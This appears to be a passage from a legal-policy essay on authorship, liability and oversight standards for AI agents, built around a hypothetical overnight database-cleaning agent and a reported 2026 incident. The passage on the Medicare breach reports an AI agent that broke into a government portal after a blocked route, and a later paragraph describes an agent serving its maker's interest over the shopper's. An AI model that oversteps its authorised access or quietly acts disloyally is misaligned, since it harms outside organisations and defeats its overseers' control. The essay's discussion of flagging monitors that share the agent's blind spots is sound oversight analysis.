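Mukherjee and Chang would drop the question of origin wherever a person's contribution and a machine's cannot be separated. They argue that a rule based on who contributed what fails when nobody can tell. A rule that ignores contributions can handle those cases, but it is too crude for works in which the person's part is easy to identify. The law could use a different rule for each kind of work, but then people would argue about which kind a work was.

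They conclude that the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibilities, a principle they call functional equivalence. They present it as a practical default and deny that it makes machines the moral equals of people. In 2025, Mukherjee and Chang wrote only that legal frameworks "may need to" do this, but in the 2026 article they say that the law must. They propose different rules for each field:

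- In copyright, the law would presume that the person who organised the process is the author. That person would have to keep records of prompts and edits and certify that they had reviewed and approved the final work. Clear evidence that the machine had worked without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption.
- In patent law, the inventors would be the people who organised the search, validated the result and reduced it to practice, even if an AI system supplied the crucial idea. Mukherjee and Chang accept that this would require new legislation in the United States.
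- For harm in high-risk fields, developers and the organisations that use their systems could be liable without proof of fault. Those that followed good practice could have their liability reduced. A compensation scheme, like the American one for vaccine injuries, could cover smaller and more widespread harms.

The chemist would benefit most. If she ran the search, tested the compound and had it made, she would be its inventor, and nobody would have to decide whether she had formed the idea or read it. The patent would then partly reward testing, which did not make the government scientists inventors of the AZT treatment. That may be sensible for drugs, since trials are expensive and ideas are becoming easier to generate. Mukherjee and Chang themselves worry that such a rule could favour predictable inventions over disruptive ones.

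Mukherjee and Chang object to present law partly because it can treat similar collaborations differently depending on whether anyone can trace who contributed what, but their own rule would do the same. Their presumption would apply only if reasonable records failed to separate the contributions of person and machine. They regard those roles as clear when someone uses an ordinary image generator, so the illustrator would still get nothing. Another illustrator might pick one of four pictures from an AI agent that had adapted to her taste for months. If nobody could tell how much of the picture came from her earlier work, she might own all of it.

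It would also require someone to decide whether the contributions are separable, which they say courts cannot do consistently. A writer with excellent records might lose the presumption because the records show which paragraphs the machine wrote, while a writer who blended their own work with the machine's more thoroughly would have a better claim to the whole text.

The factual premise is also uncertain, because Mukherjee and Chang rely on capabilities they describe as "still crystallizing". They suggest using large collections of logs to estimate how much of a work is due to the person. One method they mention is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Say a story would be worth 20 points if the person wrote it alone, 50 if the machine did and 100 if they worked together. The person adds 20 by joining first and 50 by joining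 second, so their share is 35. The machine adds 50 by joining first and 80 by joining second, so its share is 65.

Such an estimate could help to divide royalties, although Mukherjee and Chang reject proportional royalties elsewhere in the article because nobody can observe the right proportions. It could not establish who wrote a particular sentence, which a court needs to know if someone copies only that sentence. The points must also be based on some measure of value, and a story's value to its readers, its publisher and its writer may be very different.

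In cases of harm, the danger is that the law holds a person responsible too easily. Mukherjee and Chang discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's system had failed to classify the hazard correctly, and the safety driver had not intervened. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and responsibility fell on the driver. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Holding the company liable would be a reasonable remedy, since it chose the system and the conditions in which the driver worked.

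An unlawful attack can lead to criminal prosecution as well as compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court trying the officer would need to know what she understood about the radar, and it could establish that without tracing which part of the plan came from the software. Functional equivalence would change little here, because it already doesn't matter under the law of armed conflict who proposed the target.

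Mukherjee and Chang's own rules also depend on different facts in different fields. The chemist would be an inventor because she organised the search and tested the molecule. If the molecule injured patients, her employer could be liable because it chose to use the system, even if nobody had been careless.

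## Whether the tests can guide oversight of AI agents

Courts, patent offices and diplomats designed the three tests for authors, inventors and commanders, not for an office worker whose AI agent edits files overnight. Companies that use agents still need a standard for how much oversight is enough, and it may be easier to borrow one than to invent one. The argument for borrowing has four premises:

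1. The terms these laws use can describe an overseer's part in what an agent does.
2. Someone can observe that part and record it.
3. If an overseer passes the test, harm is less likely, or it is fairer to blame them for the harm that occurs.
4. The test still works when agents act faster and more ably than the people overseeing them.

If all four premises are true, a company or a regulator could adopt one of the tests, or parts of several. The two halves of the third premise are independent, because a rule can make blame fairer without preventing any accidents.

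### 5,400 actions in one night

Suppose the records manager of a furniture retailer asks an agent to clean up the customer database, then goes home. The agent works for six hours, merging duplicate accounts, correcting addresses and deleting old entries. It logs 5,400 actions, one every four seconds.

If she spent 20 seconds on each action, reviewing the log would take 30 hours, which is most of a working week. Instead, the retailer has a second program flag the riskiest 2%. That leaves her 108 actions, which take 36 minutes to review.

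By reviewing only flagged actions, she can't catch harmful ones the program misses. If 20 of the actions were harmful, the program flagged 16 of them, and she recognised half of those, she would catch eight and miss twelve, including four she never saw. She could also read 108 randomly chosen unflagged actions, but this sample would have only about an 8% chance of including any of those four. Over a hundred such nights, the samples would include about eight harmful actions, so they are more useful for checking the flagging program than for protecting customers on any one night.

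The review may also come too late. If the agent deletes an account at two in the morning and she reads about it at nine, she can only try to restore it. The retailer could require approval before each flagged action, but the agent would then stop after every 200 seconds of work on average, and someone would have to stay up to respond.

### What each law would accept

Under copyright law, the manager could read all 5,400 entries carefully and still not be the author of any of them, because approving text does not determine its expression. If she wrote a letter that the agent sent to 300 customers, she would be the author of the letter even if she never opened the log. Creative control is therefore a poor standard for oversight, because it does not depend on how carefully she reviews the agent's work.

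The Copyright Office's practice of separating human from machine contributions is more useful. A log could record which rules the manager wrote, which actions she approved and which the agent took without her approval. It would have to be more precise than the brief disclaimers the Office accepts.

The patent test would depend on what she had in mind before the agent started. "Clean up the database" is only a general goal. She would be much closer to a specific, settled idea if she told the agent to merge two accounts only when the name, email address and date of birth all match, and to delete only accounts that customers closed more than seven years ago. She could meet this test without reviewing any of the agent's actions. A settled idea helps with oversight because it gives her something to compare the log with. If she only asked for a clean-up, she has little basis for calling a particular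 merger a mistake.

A manager can decide what result she wants and which means the agent may not use, and leave the rest open. Patent law's requirement that the inventor know every limitation of the claim would be far too strict for this purpose, because people use agents to avoid working everything out themselves. A manager who could list every step might need only an ordinary program. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that even detailed instructions may not produce the expected result, because an agent has to interpret them.

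A more serious problem is that an agent may depart from a clear instruction. Mukherjee and Chang describe a research agent that uses different sources from the ones its user specified. An inventor's idea still counts if a workshop builds it badly, because the patent depends on the idea, but the retailer's customers are affected by what the agent actually did.

The law of armed conflict is better suited to this problem, because an autonomous weapon also acts after its user has released it. The limits in the Geneva texts can be applied to AI agents fairly easily. Types of target become the records an agent may change, area becomes the computer systems it can reach, and duration and scale keep their ordinary meanings. The manager could restrict the agent to customer accounts in one database, for six hours, with at most 200 deletions, and make sure that someone on the night shift can stop it.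 Then 36 minutes of review in the morning might be enough, whereas even 30 hours might be too late to help if the agent had run without these limits.

Another advantage of office work over war is that people can undo some of it. If the retailer keeps a copy of every deleted account for a month, a wrong deletion is only a nuisance. A payment or an email to a customer is harder to take back. A standard for agents should therefore set the tightest limits on actions that nobody can reverse. There was little reason to draw that distinction for attacks in the Geneva texts.

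The three laws have terms for what an overseer specified, limited and could stop, but not for whose interests an agent serves. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopper who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The shopper knew what she wanted, the agent stayed within her limit, and an accurate log would show both. A human agent who did this would have breached a duty of loyalty. Because the three laws don't cover this kind of hidden disloyalty, the first premise is only partly true.

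### Whose instruction covered the Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breach did not reach individuals' medical records.

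OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that they did so "in ways they were not directed to" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). The first description is more useful because an agent with a broad research task takes many steps that nobody directed, and most of them are harmless. The important question is therefore which steps the task authorised.

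The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others, called principals. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent's authority covers what the principal asked for and what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for doing it. If a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100, the agent may choose between a courier at $95 and the postal service at $75, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

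Choosing a government website as a source is like choosing the courier. Breaking into the website is different because, as Riedl and Desai note, a principal's authority never overrides the law. On the published facts, OpenAI's instruction covered the search for spending figures, but no instruction covered the break-in.

This could leave no one responsible. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a principal is not liable for acts that go beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. A human agent would then be personally liable, but a court cannot fine or imprison software. Under vicarious liability, a principal is also liable for harm that an agent causes within the scope of their relationship, but lawyers could dispute whether a break-in during an authorised search is within that scope.

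A court would probably not need to settle that argument. *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law only to analyse the problem, and reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents under common law, though some scholars disagree. A court could instead consider whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it set the agent to work.

Arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular breach would be a weak defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues from older negligence cases that a company has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and treats an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. OpenAI may also have had warnings. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees raised concerns about poor monitoring of tests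 months before agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. California sued OpenAI over its safeguards on 16 November, so a court may soon have to decide how much care is enough.

The Medicare breach also helps show which parts of these tests are worth borrowing. A more settled idea of the task, such as "use only published figures", would have ruled out the breach, but the existing instruction already did. Separating human from machine contributions would have shown that a machine broke in, which nobody disputes. A limit on area would have prevented the breach. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, so its agents work from stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the breach, though that is harder for outsiders to check.

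### Records that nobody reads

According to Stone, OpenAI had records of the breach but did not discover what had happened until 11 August, 54 days later, when it reviewed "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company did not discover or disclose two other incidents, which it rated "critical", until months after they happened.

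The amount of material explains some of the delay. OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*). The company estimates that one person reading 240 words a minute, without sleeping, would need about 66 million years to read it all (IT之家, 2026, *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查*). It therefore uses AI to help screen the records.

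The second premise is easy to accept if it only means that a computer can store what happened. The furniture retailer's log can show what the manager typed, which limits she set, and when she approved or stopped something, but not whether she understood what she approved. If an entry was on her screen for twenty seconds, she may have read it carefully or not looked at it at all. As with the bank clerk, the retailer would learn more by planting a few errors and seeing whether she caught them.

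Technical records can also leave out who was in charge. Blycha and colleagues point out that current software protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company and attaching legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. They are promoting their own design, and they list empirical validation as an open question. But the basic idea is sensible and takes little work to apply. A log should name the person who set the agent's limits as well as the account the agent used.

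If an AI agent causes harm, the company that ran it may have a reason to hide its records. An artist who wants a copyright, by contrast, usually benefits from producing her drafts and may lose if she has thrown them away. Stone notes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, which lets them obscure their liability. A rule that adopts copyright's record-keeping should therefore also adopt the penalty for having no records. If a company cannot show what limits it set, a regulator could presume that it set none.

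### Whether passing the test prevents harm

Researchers do not seem to have compared agents whose overseers would pass one of these tests with agents whose overseers would not. The indirect evidence is discouraging for approval of single actions, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The evidence is better for having a settled idea of the task, since West Point cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well when they could compare an aircraft with a guide. The manager could use her written rules for merging accounts in much the same way.

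Limits such as a cap of 200 deletions work even when nobody is watching the agent. But the manager can set a cap too high, and an agent can do serious harm within a sensible one, for example by deleting the records of the retailer's 200 best customers.

The person who sets the limits may also think only of her own company. Stone observes that an agent can create work for people who have never used one. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, took until 15 September to confirm the weakness that OpenAI had reported on the 10th. They had no say in the agent's task or limits, and they learned from OpenAI's email whose agent it was. Riedl and Desai note that the law of agency encourages human agents to disclose whom they work for, partly to protect outsiders like these.

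Another reason to borrow more from the law of armed conflict than from copyright or patent law is that its rules on attacks exist largely to protect people who have no part in the decision. Copyright and patent law consider the public's interest in using works and inventions, but not whether someone supervised a machine safely. A precise idea of a task would satisfy patent law's test even if the task were harmful.

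### Blame for people without control

Suppose the agent deletes 50 of the retailer's best customers, and the manager approves all 50 deletions when she reviews the 108 flagged actions. The retailer then has a record showing that she approved them. But the retailer chose the 2% threshold, allowed her 36 minutes and turned down her request for a lower cap on deletions. She would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the actions of an automated system over which they had limited control.

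A borrowed test could make this more common, because any test that requires evidence of a person's involvement also identifies someone to blame. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, law professors cited by Mukherjee and Chang, caution that adding a human to a system does not guarantee accountability. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the manager some protection because the companies owe the duties, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining her.

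The law of armed conflict suggests a fairer division of responsibility, since a commander cannot pass on the duty to verify targets by giving an operator a button to press. Likewise, whoever could change the threshold, the time for review and the limits should answer for them. The manager should answer for what she did with the time and information she had. If she clicked through all 108 actions in two minutes, some of the blame is hers. The tracing condition would be a useful check because it requires at least one person to understand both the agent and their own responsibility for it.

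However, blaming people only for what they controlled gives them a reason to control and know as little as possible. A director could avoid asking what the company's agents do. Blycha and colleagues answer this objection well, drawing mainly on Australian, British and American law. Directors must take reasonable steps to stay informed about their company, so they ought to know about harm from agents that employees use without approval. Ignorance excuses only someone who had no duty and no practical way to find out.

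The company cannot blame the machine either. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

It may be fair to make a company pay even if nobody in it was careless. Mukherjee and Chang mention an old rule that makes the owner of a domestic animal strictly liable for it if they know it is abnormally dangerous. The owner need not have had control over the bite. A retailer that profits from an agent can buy insurance and spread the cost of the agent's mistakes, whereas a records manager cannot. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage the risk. That is a real drawback when the agent is useful and fairly safe, but such a rule is partly meant to discourage the most dangerous uses.

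### Faster and abler agents

If the retailer's next agent is ten times as fast, it will log 54,000 actions in a night, and reviewing 2% of them will take six hours. To keep the review at 36 minutes, the retailer would have to flag only 0.2%. The manager would do as much work as before, but the flagging program would make far more of the decisions.

Speed also weakens a person's power to stop an agent. If someone takes a minute to notice a problem and halt the agent, the slower agent completes 15 more actions and the faster one 150. A time limit also restricts the faster agent less, because it can do ten times as much in the same six hours. A cap of 200 deletions allows the same amount of damage at any speed. Of the limits borrowed from weapons law, limits on quantity are therefore the least affected by speed. However, the adopted Geneva text no longer mentions the number of engagements.

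More capable agents cause a different problem, because their managers may be unable to judge their work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard statement of American agency law, under which a principal's right of control presupposes that the principal retains the capacity throughout to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. A manager who cannot assess an agent's work can still stop it, but she may not know what instructions would improve it.

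People hire agents who are more capable than they are. A client can rarely judge a lawyer's argument, but we don't usually say the client has lost control of the case. The client, though, also relies on the lawyer's training, licence and duty of loyalty, and on the penalties for breaking the rules. Riedl and Desai point out that software agents cannot face the financial and even criminal penalties that human agents can. If overseers are to rely on agents they cannot assess, someone else has to test the agents and take responsibility for the results.

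Another reply is that overseers can build their judgement into the automation. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American statement to the Geneva group that an operator who only reflexively approves strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment", while "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". By that reasoning, a manager who designs good limits and tests the flagging program may exercise more judgement than one who reads 5,400 entries with little attention.

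Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust a person can have in the machine's performance. They compare weapons with self-driving cars. In a 2018 guidance document, the US Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver. If a car crashes less often without a driver's interventions, requiring them would lead to more deaths. The fourth premise could therefore fail for a good reason, if a system becomes reliable enough to need less human control.

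That may already be reasonable for some narrow office tasks. But cars repeat much the same task, and people can count the crashes. A general-purpose agent may merge accounts one day and research medical spending the next. A year of successful account merges would be weak evidence that the agent will not break into a website when it cannot find the figures it needs.

More capable agents also make the limits themselves harder to maintain. The Medicare agent moved on to a second organisation when it could not get what it was looking for from the first. Aviv Nahum, a security executive quoted by Smalley and Greig, says that agents can "keep pursuing an objective when the obvious route is blocked", and calls for independent enforcement and strong isolation. A written instruction to stay out of other people's systems is weaker than a network connection that does not reach them. A loitering munition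 eventually runs out of fuel whatever its software does, and an agent's limits should be just as hard for it to change.

The same goes for any program that monitors the agent. If the retailer builds its flagging program on the same model as the agent, both may treat the same mistaken deletion as routine, in which case the manager will never see it. OpenAI's search of its own records carries a similar risk, because people are unlikely to read most of what its AI screening doesn't flag.
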